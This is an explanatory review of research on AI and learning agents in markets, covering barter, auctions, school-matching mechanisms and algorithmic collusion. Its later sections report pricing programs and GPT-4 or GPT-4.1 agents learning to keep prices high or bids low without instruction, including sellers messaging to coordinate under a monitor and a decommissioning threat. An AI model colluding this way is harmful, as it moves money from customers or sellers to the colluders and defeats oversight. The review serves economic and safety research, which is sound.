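In a third experiment, two agents who knew what each other owned exchanged goods without money, using up to eight messages. With two goods, giving the agents exact values instead of rankings helped some models and hurt others. The share of possible gains they achieved rose from 72% to 86% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 69% to 79% for GPT-6 Luna, but fell from 98% to 91% for GPT-6 Sol and from 97% to 88% for GPT-5.1.

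An example with values from the study shows how the extra information can reduce total gains. Agent A owns two units of X and one of Y, and values X at 45 and Y at 55. Agent B owns one unit of X and two of Y, and values X at 95 and Y at 5.

| Exchange | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X for one Y | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Two X for two Y | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| One X for two Y | 65 | 85 | 150 |

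If A knows only that B prefers X, the obvious proposal is to swap two for two. If A knows that B values X at 95 and Y at 5, it can demand both units of Y for one X and be confident that B still gains. Compared with the two-for-two swap, this more than triples A's gain but reduces the combined gain by a quarter. Erdogan and colleagues reproduce a set of conversations in which two Claude Sonnet 5 agents followed this pattern. The agents swapped one for one when they knew only their own values, two for two when they knew each other's rankings, and one for two when they knew each other's exact values.

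The last exchange isn't clearly a failure. It is worse for B and better for A, and splits the gains more evenly. In a market with money, B could pay A for the second X and both could end up better off. Without money, A would have to give up 45 for B's benefit. The instructions also encouraged hard bargaining. They told agents not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable, and to calculate the other side's gain when they had exact values. The auction instructions were much plainer, so they are less likely to explain the losses there.

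The two-good markets also made rankings unusually informative. Each agent's two values added up to 100, and the agents had opposite preferences, so each good was always worth more to the agent that preferred it. The total gain was therefore largest when each agent traded away everything the other side preferred. This simple swap worked even though the agents didn't know about the pattern.

That shortcut fails with ten goods. An agent may value its fifth-ranked good more than the other agent does, which can't be inferred from the ranking. In the ten-good markets, having each agent hand over everything it owned more of achieved only 43% to 72% of the possible gains. Exact values led to better proposals from all ten models and larger realised gains for nine, with GPT-6 Sol almost unchanged. GPT-5.1 rose from 64% to 80%.

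Longer conversations can partly make up for not being told other traders' values. When Erdogan and colleagues extended the two-good negotiations from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's efficiency rose by 31 percentage points if the agents started out knowing only their own values, and by 3 points if they also knew the other traders' exact values.

### Giving the values to a mediator

Exact values worked best when a mediator used them. Erdogan and colleagues tested four of the models with a mediator, which was another copy of the same model told to maximise the total gains. It proposed one exchange of the two goods, and each trader privately accepted or rejected it. When the mediator had exact values, the total gains were close to the maximum. In direct negotiation over the same markets, all four models did better with rankings than with exact values.

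When the mediator knew only the traders' rankings or less, direct negotiation produced larger gains than mediation, because the traders could learn from each other while the mediator had only one attempt.

The test changed several things at once, including the proposing agent's goal and whether traders could make counteroffers. In the example above, a mediator would propose two X for two Y, and A would accept a gain of 20 because it would otherwise gain nothing. Taking away A's chance to demand more may matter as much as what the mediator knows.

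The mediator also received the true values, which a real mediator would have to ask the traders for. If A claimed to value X at 57 instead of 45, the two-for-two exchange would appear to leave A worse off by 4. The mediator would then have to propose one X for two Y, the exchange A wanted.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro in two double auctions

Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in both this auction and the continuous market that Struski and colleagues built. It reached 97% efficiency in the sealed auction with rankings and 78% with exact values, compared with 58% to 83% in the continuous market. The two experiments differed in many ways:

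| | Sealed auction | Continuous market |
|---|---|---|
| Traders | 3 buyers, 3 sellers | 11 buyers, 11 sellers |
| Worthwhile trades | 1 to 3 | 5, plus 1 that adds nothing |
| Decisions | One price each | Repeated offers, up to 300 turns per round |
| Trading price | Midpoint of bid and ask | The standing offer |
| Knowledge of others' values | Rankings or exact values | None |
| Knowledge of others' offers | None | All orders so far |
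| Rounds | 1 | 5 |
| Reasoning setting | Low | Default |

The first round of the continuous market is the fairest comparison, because traders in the sealed auction had no earlier rounds to learn from. Gemini's efficiency in that round was 83%, 14 percentage points below the 97% result.

The trading rules are the most likely cause of the remaining gap. In Chupilkin's experiment, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more efficient in a sealed auction than in a continuous one, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more efficient in the continuous one. The rankings may also have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, since agents in the continuous market had nothing equivalent.

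Running Struski and colleagues' 22-trader market as a sealed auction, with each agent knowing only its own limit, would separate these explanations.

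## Truthful reporting in sealed-bid auctions and matching schemes

In a strategy-proof mechanism, reporting truthfully is always the best strategy, whereas in a double auction an agent can gain by misstating its limit price and has to judge by how much. People often misreport even in strategy-proof mechanisms. Newer language models report more truthfully than people in several of these mechanisms, but rewording the rules can eliminate that difference.

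### First-price, second-price and ascending auctions

In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A bidder who offers the item's full value can't make a profit, so bidders bid less than the item is worth to them. If n bidders have independent values that are equally likely to be anywhere from zero to some maximum, each should bid (n − 1)/n of their value in equilibrium, which is two thirds when there are three bidders.

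In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and each bidder does best to bid the item's full value to them, whatever the others do. An ascending clock auction produces the same outcome, but the price rises in steps and the remaining bidders choose at each step whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. Each bidder does best to stay until the price reaches the item's value to them.

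People follow this policy more often in the clock auction than in the sealed one. The economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation in 2017. He called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a participant might abandon the right strategy, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it.

Suppose a bidder values the item at $34 and the clock stands at $20. If the bidder stays and plans to leave at $34, they gain zero at worst. Leaving now gains exactly zero, so staying is obviously right. In the sealed auction, bidding $34 also gains zero at worst, but bidding $30 could gain $34 if everyone else bids nothing. To see that $34 is still the better bid, the bidder has to notice that it would also have gained $34 in that case, and then compare the two bids in every other case.

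### How language models bid

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran auctions in which three copies of the same language model bid against each other. They told each copy to maximise expected profit and compared its bids with the theoretical optimum. For the human comparison, they used a simple statistical model to reconstruct people's bids from the summary figures in earlier experiments.

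The table shows the average error as a percentage of the average optimal bid. In the last three rows, the bidders' values share a common component, so a bidder with a high value can expect rivals to have high values too. A dash means there were fewer than 30 usable bids. The Claude model is 3.5 Haiku, the Gemini model is 2.0 Flash, and the Llama model is the small Llama 3 8B.

| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5 mini | Llama |
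|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 25% | 28% | 24% | 27% | 0.1% | 38% |
| Second-price | 6% | 9% | 10% | 3% | 0.2% | 55% |
| Second-price, linked values | 9% | 11% | 10% | 8% | 1.4% | 53% |
| Clock, exits hidden | 6% | 0.5% | – | 1.3% | – | – |
| Clock, exits visible | 4% | 0.8% | 6% | – | – | – |

GPT-5 mini, the only reasoning model and the newest of the five, bid almost perfectly in the sealed auctions. In the clock auctions it stated the right strategy but never went through the steps, so it made no bids and would have been no use to a principal in a real auction.

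Like people, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and better in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones. The sizes of the errors are harder to compare, because the human bidders in the first two rows faced four or nine rivals instead of two, and the figures for them are reconstructions.

The errors also differed in direction. In the human second-price experiment, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and only 6% were below it. Of the GPT-4o bids that missed by more than 2%, 81% were too low, as were all of Gemini's misses. Claude's errors were usually too high, like people's. Overbidding raises the price a winner pays and underbidding lowers it, so replacing people with GPT-4o agents would probably shift money from sellers to buyers even if the same bidders won.

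Shah and colleagues also tested first-price and second-price auctions in which the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate of its value. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated most, and may pay too much. Even GPT-5 mini made sizeable errors, 30% in the first-price auctions and 15% in the second-price ones. These errors can cost the principal money, but they don't reduce allocative efficiency, because the surplus is the same whoever wins.

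### First-price habits in second-price auctions

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, studied why models underbid. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B values from $0 to $49 and had each model write a short plan before bidding. In the second-price auction, the most common plan was to shade, or bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible only in a first-price auction. GPT-4o planned to shade in 66% of first-price auctions and 68% of second-price ones. It also planned to shade in 60% of third-price auctions, where the best policy is to bid above value.

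The ascending clock auction largely fixed the underbidding. Gemma's bids were $5.30 too low on average in the sealed auction and 30 cents too low in the clock auction, while GPT-4o's shortfall dropped from $3.30 to 50 cents. Bidders in the clock auction couldn't see when rivals left, so the improvement can't have come from extra information about them.

Changing only the explanation of the sealed auction also helped. The average error fell from $3.20 with the standard rules to $1.95 when the rules added "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay", and to $1.29 when they explained what happens after winning and after losing. More reasoning did not always improve bidding, since the models bid worse when asked to predict their rivals' behaviour, which they had nothing to gain from considering.

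GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly needed the help. Their average error was 3 cents, and many of their plans contained a formal argument for honest bidding. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the rules without changing the auction. They told bidders that the highest rival bid would set their "price to win", and that they would win at this price if they bid above it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid honestly, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 12 cents to $2.24.

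In 145 of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly derived the first-price formula but applied it to the wrong auction, which explains its error. With three bidders, the formula gives a bid of two thirds of value. The average value was $24.50, so the expected error is about $8.17, close to the one observed. It seems that the model could produce the textbook answers to both auctions but misidentified which one it was in.

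### Accurate bids and efficient auctions

A mistake this large doesn't necessarily waste any surplus. If all three bidders bid a third below their values, their bids stay in the same order and the item still goes to the bidder who values it most. The seller's revenue falls by a third, but efficiency remains 100%.

Surplus disappears when bidders make different mistakes. Suppose one bidder shades its bid by a third while two rivals bid their true values, and all values are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. The shading bidder then loses to someone who values the item less in about 19% of auctions. The two values are usually close in these cases, so the market loses only about 3% of the possible surplus. The shading agent's principal bears all of that loss, and its expected gain drops by 26%.

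*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) measured honesty and efficiency separately in a small test of two Llama models. Both produced the efficient outcome in all 30 runs. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly its true value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 75 to 100 and equalled its true value only once. Presumably no rival's bid was close enough to change the winner. With closer rivals, the same bids could have given the item to the wrong bidder.

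### Deferred acceptance and two alternatives

Matching schemes allocate places without prices, so participants report rankings instead of values. Three students and three schools with one place each are enough to show how the main procedures differ. The table lists each student's preferences and the order in which two of the schools admit students. It leaves out the third school, West, because its order doesn't matter here.

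| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | South | North | West |
| Ben | North | South | West |
| Cal | North | West | South |
| North's priorities | Ann | Cal | Ben |
| South's priorities | Ben | Ann | Cal |

Under deferred acceptance, Ann first applies to South, while Ben and Cal apply to North. North provisionally keeps Cal and rejects Ben, who applies to South and displaces Ann. Ann then applies to North and displaces Cal, who goes to West. Everyone ends up with their second choice. The result is stable, because no student and school would both prefer each other to their current match, but Ann and Ben would both like to swap places.

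Cal's temporary place at North didn't help Cal, but it caused Ben's rejection and everything that followed. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance is a variant that looks for such cases. Here it removes North from Cal's list and runs the procedure again. Ann and Ben now get their first choices, South and North, and Cal still gets West. The matching is no longer stable, because Cal would rather be at North and has priority over Ben there.

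In **top trading cycles**, each student points to their favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority. Ann points to South, South to Ben, Ben to North and North to Ann. This closes a loop, so Ann and Ben in effect trade their priorities and get their first choices, and Cal gets West.

Students can't gain by misreporting under deferred acceptance or top trading cycles, but they sometimes can under the efficiency-adjusted variant. Suppose Ben really prefers West to South. If he reports this honestly under the variant, he gets West, because Cal keeps North and the chain of rejections never starts. If he falsely ranks South second, the procedure runs as before, so he gets North and Cal loses it. Under top trading cycles, Ben gets North with either list.

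### Matching by negotiation and by mechanism

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested these procedures with GPT-5.2 (reasoning switched off) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each market had five agents on each side. The researchers used five sets of preferences, described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries, and ran 100 trials of every combination. They let all agents know everyone's preferences because this makes manipulation easiest.

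They also added random serial dictatorship, in which applicants pick in a random order, and the Boston mechanism, in which schools admit students permanently at each step. Under the Boston mechanism, a student who ranks a popular school first and is rejected may find their second choice already full.

For comparison, agents also negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds, either with random partners or with partners the applicants chose. The table shows how often each market's outcomes were stable and how often they were efficient. An outcome counts as efficient here if no applicant could do better without another doing worse. Unlike the share of surplus used for double auctions, this measure counts a near miss as a failure.

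| Market | Stable | Efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, random partners | At most 60% | At most 46% |
| Negotiation, chosen partners | Mostly below 70% | Mostly below 70% |
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% | Varies with preferences |
| Efficiency-adjusted variant | Less than deferred acceptance | Mostly 60–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Less than deferred acceptance | Mostly 80–100% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Less than deferred acceptance | At least 99% |
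| Boston | Less than deferred acceptance | Less than the variant or top trading cycles |

Negotiation with chosen partners sometimes worked very well, producing stable outcomes in 99% to 100% of trials in three settings. For one set of preferences, GPT-5.2 negotiated efficient outcomes in 84% to 93% of trials.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to negotiation, because agents could not leave a match once they had agreed to it, whereas deferred acceptance keeps matches provisional. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) describes earlier simulations by Axtell and Kimbrough in which participants searched for partners and could rematch. Average welfare was higher than under deferred acceptance, but stability was no longer guaranteed. Letting language-model agents break off a match would show how much of the mechanisms' advantage comes from keeping matches provisional.

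Misreporting also affected efficiency. For three of the five sets of preferences, all three procedures in the example above would have been efficient if agents had reported honestly. In practice, deferred acceptance produced efficient outcomes more often than the other two procedures for two of these three sets, because fewer agents misreported under it.

### Honesty compared with people

The next table gives the share of applicants who submitted their true ranking.

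| Procedure | Strategy-proof | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted variant | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |

The figures for deferred acceptance and its variant are the most comparable because they cover two sets of preferences from a human experiment by Claudia Cerrone and colleagues, and Hoshino and colleagues reused its instructions. The other human figures come from separate studies with different designs.

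People in Cerrone's experiment were more honest under the variant, where lying can pay off, than under deferred acceptance, where it can't. The models were more honest under deferred acceptance. But the human pattern may not be general. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports the first laboratory experiment on school choice with parents as participants. Misreporting was common under every procedure, and honesty did not differ significantly between deferred acceptance and the variant.

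Zhu and colleagues also tested their older models on deferred acceptance, with four students and four schools. On average, 4.2% of the pairs in a submitted ranking were in the wrong order. A ranking of four schools has six pairs, so a single mistake puts at least 17% of them in the wrong order. At most about a quarter of the rankings therefore contained a mistake, which suggests that even these models reported truthfully more often than most human groups.

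Hoshino and colleagues interpret the agents' behaviour as more rational and strategic than people's. The Boston results support this, because agents who misreported there often got better matches. Under the efficiency-adjusted variant, misreporting rarely improved an agent's match and often worsened it, even when preferences made successful manipulation possible, so the lower honesty there looks more like failed attempts at manipulation than skill.

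### Why top trading cycles drew more misreports

Models that followed their incentives would have been more honest under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted variant. GPT-5.2 usually was, but Gemini was usually less honest. Since an agent can't gain by misreporting under top trading cycles, Gemini's misreports there must have been mistakes.

Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the rules may have been too complicated. This could explain why both procedures produced less truthful reporting than random serial dictatorship, whose rules are very simple. It doesn't explain why Gemini did worse with top trading cycles than with the variant, whose rules are at least as complicated. The variant includes all of deferred acceptance, plus a search for applicants like Cal and repeated reruns.

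The wording of the instructions better explains Gemini's results. The instructions for the variant included a note that automatically removing a school from an applicant's list "will never change your final admission", but those for top trading cycles had no such reassurance. A note like this can have a large effect. When Zhu and colleagues told agents under deferred acceptance that "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate", the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 4.2% to 0.2%.

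But GPT-5.2 received the same instructions and did the opposite, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. The models may also have differed in what they recognised. Some agents mentioned mechanism names and dominant strategies in their written reasoning, although the instructions contained neither. A model that recognises top trading cycles can recall that truthful reporting is the best strategy without working it out. The variant's instructions begin with the rules of deferred acceptance, so a model might also recall the advice for that procedure and report truthfully for the wrong reason.

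GPT-5.2's behaviour fits this idea, since it misreported more when the instructions described job seekers and companies than when they described students or parents, although the rules and preferences were the same. Much of the writing on these mechanisms is about school places, which may have made the advice easier to recall. Hoshino and colleagues don't report how often each model named a mechanism, so this remains a guess. Adding the same reassurance to the rules for top trading cycles would test the wording explanation, and describing the procedures in unfamiliar terms would test the recall explanation.

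The exact prompt behind the 95% figure is also unknown, because the example that Hoshino and colleagues print for deferred acceptance contains the rules of the efficiency-adjusted variant. This is probably a printing error, since agents reading identical rules under both mechanisms would be unlikely to differ so consistently in honesty.

### Honest reports of the wrong preferences

These experiments involved only three bidders or ten matching agents, who met once and so could not learn from their mistakes or settle into bidding low together, as some learning algorithms do. Switching off GPT-5.2's reasoning may also have worsened the matching results.

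A more serious limitation is that the researchers gave every agent its value or ranking. *From Preference to Reciprocity* points out that deferred acceptance takes participants' rankings as given, and instead studies agents whose preferences develop as they interact. A real agent would have to infer its principal's ranking from instructions or past choices, and could get it wrong.

In the three-student market, suppose again that Ben prefers West to South, but his agent believes the opposite and truthfully reports that belief. If the agent had the right list, deferred acceptance would send Ann to South and Cal to North, their first choices, and Ben to West, his second. With the mistaken list, Ann gets North and Cal gets West, their second choices, and Ben gets South, the school he likes least.

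A mistake about one student's second and third choices made all three worse off. These experiments compare an agent's report with the list it was given, so by their measures every agent told the truth and the outcome was stable.

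## Collusion among learning agents

Agents that meet repeatedly in the same market may learn to stop competing, even if nobody tells them to. Researchers have produced this result with pricing programs, automated bidders and language models. Collusion doesn't necessarily make a market inefficient, because it mostly moves money from one side of the market to the other.

### What a cartel costs

Suppose the sellers in Smith's 22-trader market refuse to sell below a fixed price, and the sellers with the lowest costs make the sales.

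| Price | Trades | Sellers' profit | Buyers' profit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (equilibrium) | 6 | $3.75 | $3.75 | $7.50 |
| $2.25 | 5 | $5.00 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| $2.50 | 4 | $5.50 | $1.50 | $7.00 |
| $2.75 | 3 | $5.25 | $0.75 | $6.00 |

The sellers' combined profit is highest at a price of $2.50. Buyers then lose $2.25 compared with equilibrium, of which $1.75 goes to the sellers and 50 cents is lost because the fifth pair no longer trades. A perfect cartel would reduce the buyers' gains by 60% and still leave the market 93% efficient.

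More surplus disappears if higher-cost sellers make sales in place of lower-cost ones. Eight sellers have costs of $2.50 or less, and if four of them were chosen at random to sell, the surplus would average $5.00 (67%). The cartel would also have to stop its members from undercutting. The seller with a cost of $1.75 earns 25 cents at equilibrium and sells nothing at $2.50, so it has a strong incentive to offer a lower price.

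### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms selling similar but not identical products. A separate program set each firm's price by Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimates and corrects them by trial and error. Each program could choose between 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That gives 225 possible pairs of past prices and a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price it might charge after each pair. An entry estimates the long-run profit from that choice. After every period the program updates one entry:

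New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for next period)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets how much future profit counts (0.95 in the main runs). The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, though less often over time. It has no information about demand and can't communicate with its rival.

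In this market, undercutting a rival's high price is profitable only if the rival doesn't respond. With 100 potential customers, each firm earns 22.3 per period at the competitive price of 1.47, the price at which neither could gain by changing only its own. If one owner controlled both firms, it would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 from each. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 41 for that period. It gains about 7 from the cut, but would lose about 11 in a single later period at competitive profits.

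Early on, the rival chooses prices at random. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that programs can't learn to collude in this phase, because a random price can't punish a price cut. As random choices become rarer, each program's price starts to depend on the previous pair of prices. If the rival tends to answer a low price with a low price, the poor profits that follow a cut lower the program's estimate for cutting. Eventually that estimate can fall below the one for leaving the price alone, without either program needing to understand why.

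Calvano and colleagues tested pricing programs with 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration. Average profits were between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other typically cut its own price by about 13% in response, and in most cases prices had recovered after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

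They also ran the programs in conditions where collusion shouldn't work. Programs without memory can't punish a price cut, and they priced almost competitively. When δ was 0.35, which gives future profits little weight, the profit measure fell to 16%, and rounding to the nearest available price could explain about 12 of those 16 points. Adding firms lowered the measure less than one might hope, to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

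High prices waste more surplus here than in the double auction, because they deter some customers who value the product at more than it costs to make. Under the simulation's demand formula, the market realises about 99% of possible surplus at competitive prices and 85% at monopoly prices. When prices rise from the competitive to the monopoly level, firms gain about 59 cents for every dollar customers lose.

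### Slow learning and artificial markets

The programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle in a typical setting. If firms changed prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged this problem but noted that profits began to rise above the competitive level much earlier.

Firms might also train their programs in a simulation first. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained programs with new rivals. The profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old rival. But the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at profits somewhat below the original level. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* has since shown that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster than these programs in the same kind of market, although only in some runs.

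The speed objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2020, but the objection that the setting is artificial is harder to dismiss. When Calvano and colleagues let one firm enter and leave at random, the profit measure dropped below 60% and undercutting was often profitable. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found less collusion between Q-learning programs when the two firms' price changes were less synchronised, and suggests that concerns may be exaggerated where programs can't easily see and react to each other's current prices.

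High prices can also result from a failure to learn. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites work in which seemingly collusive outcomes came from programs that explored too little. Calvano and colleagues have good evidence against this explanation for their own programs, since about half ended up playing a best response to each other and most of the others came close.

### Low bids in first-price auctions

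Buyers can collude too, by keeping their bids low. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated first-price and second-price auctions with two Q-learning bidders. Each bidder valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The bidders kept no memory of past auctions except their current estimate of each bid's payoff. In a single auction of either type, both should bid 0.95. The researchers ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. Revenue averaged 0.95 in second-price auctions but only 0.24 in first-price auctions.

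Suppose both programs bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per auction on average. The low bids then go through a cycle:

1. One program happens to try 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65.
2. The other now earns nothing. Its estimate for 0.30 falls, and it starts trying other bids.
3. If it also settles on 0.35, each earns 0.325, which is less than they were earning at 0.30. The program that moved first hasn't updated its estimate for 0.30 since, so that bid still looks good, and it tries to go back.
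4. With some luck, both come down at about the same time and the cycle starts again.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so when the bids are unequal it learns to lower its bid to just above its rival's, and the two bids are likely to meet again at a low price. In a second-price auction, the winner pays its rival's bid, so lowering its own saves nothing. The loser still has a reason to raise its bid, and bids climb until they reach 0.95.

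Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation against three others.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auctions have one bid that is best whatever the rival does | Charge the winner a small part of its own bid, which removes that property | Bids stayed competitive |
| Low bidders in first-price auctions have fewer profitable alternatives to find | Let programs try only the next bid up or down | Little change in either auction |
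| Second-price bidders never discover low bids | Start both programs at 0.40 | Second-price bids rose to the competitive level, first-price bids stayed low |
| First-price winners have a reason to come down | Add an artificial push towards low bids | Bids fell below the competitive level in both auctions |

The remedy was to tell both bidders, after each auction, the lowest bid that would have won. A program can then calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update all 19 estimates at once. In the example, once one bidder moves to 0.35, the other's next results show that 0.30 would earn nothing. Both programs' estimates for 0.30 fall while the bids are at 0.35, so neither goes back to bidding 0.30. With this change, bids rose almost to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price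 to first-price.

Feedback might not always help. *Market Design for AI Algorithms*, a short survey of later work by Banchio and Skrzypacz, describes simulations by Francesco Decarolis and colleagues in which bidders did remember past play. With more detailed information, those bidders tended to earn more and the auctioneer less, perhaps because the bidders could see whom to punish. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the low first-price revenue to specific versions of Q-learning used by identical bidders.

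The auctions were still efficient, because the item always went to one of the two bidders and both valued it at 1. The 0.71 the seller lost per auction went entirely to the bidders. The seller loses the same revenue whether or not the bidders' behavior counts as collusion. Calvano and colleagues might say it doesn't, since they reserve the word for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. These bidders had no memory, so they couldn't punish anyone.

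### Language models that set prices

Language models are already trained, so the objection about slow learning doesn't apply to them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. The agents saw up to 100 periods of past prices and their own sales, and wrote themselves notes for the next period. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

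The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. In the first, they told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level of 1.47 under both prompts. They averaged 1.69 under the second and were clearly higher under the first, where profits were close to the monopoly level. When the two agents had different prompts, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more.

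In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Average profit was 27.2, which was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If both firms had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32, so prices must have varied a good deal between firms, periods or runs.

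To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. This experiment is better evidence than the notes alone because it shows that changing the text changes the price, although the swap also erased the agent's other notes.

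The evidence for actual punishment is weaker. A 10-cent price cut by one agent predicted a cut by the other in the next period of only about 1 cent with the first prompt and a fifth of a cent with the second. Responses that small probably wouldn't make undercutting unprofitable. The expectation of a price war seems to have deterred the agents from undercutting more than their rivals' actual responses did.

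Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 in first-price auctions between two bidders with equal values. When the prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value, so the seller received about 77% of it. When the prompt instead pointed out that higher bids win more often, the seller received about 99%. The bidders knew after each auction what bid would have won. This feedback restored competition between Q-learning programs, but it was not enough to restore it fully here.

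Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, later tested ways to lower prices. The study found the same difference between the two prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, though its prices were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought the first prompt's results close to that level, and adding a competitor that priced at random had the strongest effect.

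*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices high, while mixed pairs did so less. In its tests, instructing agents to avoid collusion brought prices down to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the competitive level. This conflicts with Garra's result for warnings, perhaps because the models and wording differed. A firm that voluntarily adopted the instruction would make almost no profit, since it would be selling near cost.

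Sellers can also collude by market division, in which each takes certain products, customers or regions and acts as a monopolist there. Lin and colleagues study this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, where language models compete in several goods at once. Market division is not possible in the pricing experiments above, because each firm sells only one product.

### Sellers who can talk to each other

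*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* let sellers message each other in all but one of the conditions described below. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The main tests used GPT-4.1. Under "oversight", a monitor read the messages and sellers risked losing their licences. Under "pressure", the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents that didn't keep profit margins healthy.

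The last column is a rough calculation from the average price and the sellers' total profit. Every trade creates $20 of surplus, so the market's efficiency equals the share of the 150 possible trades that took place.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Implied efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 53% |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 29% |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 39% |
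| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 15% |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 19% |

Sellers who could send messages asked higher prices and wrote more about coordinating, but they earned less on average because they sold less. A successful cartel would have raised its members' profits. The profit ranges with and without messages overlap, however, so messaging may not have reduced profits. In all five conditions, the low number of trades suggests that much of the surplus was lost, and sellers captured only a small part of what was available.

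With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, the quantity wanted equals the quantity offered at any price from $80 to $100. The study treats prices above $90 as higher than competitive, but $90 is only the midpoint of that range. At the average price of $96, sellers got most of the gain from trade, which could result from hard bargaining as easily as from collusion.

### A control for failed competition

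Struski and colleagues object more generally to inferring collusion from high prices, because researchers who do so assume that agents who weren't colluding would reach equilibrium. The language models in Struski and colleagues' own market often failed to reach it. GPT-5.4 mini's sellers also mostly cut their asks by one cent at a time, although they couldn't send messages. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* counts such cuts as a possible signal between colluding sellers, but Struski and colleagues argue that the cuts may simply show agents anchoring on the prices they can see.

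The objection is strong against that study but weaker against Fish and colleagues. When GPT-4 was the only seller in a market, it found the monopoly price in all of its main test runs, so it could at least optimise when demand was steady. Finding the best price is harder against a rival that keeps changing its own, though, and GPT-4 might have failed at this without colluding.

A suitable control would keep the same agents, values and rules but make retaliation impossible by giving each agent new opponents every round, with no record of its past actions. If sellers averaged $2.20 when they met repeatedly and $2.15 among strangers, only 5 cents of the 20-cent excess over the equilibrium price could be due to collusion. Agents among strangers would also need price records from a similar market, or they would have less chance to learn about supply and demand than agents who met repeatedly.

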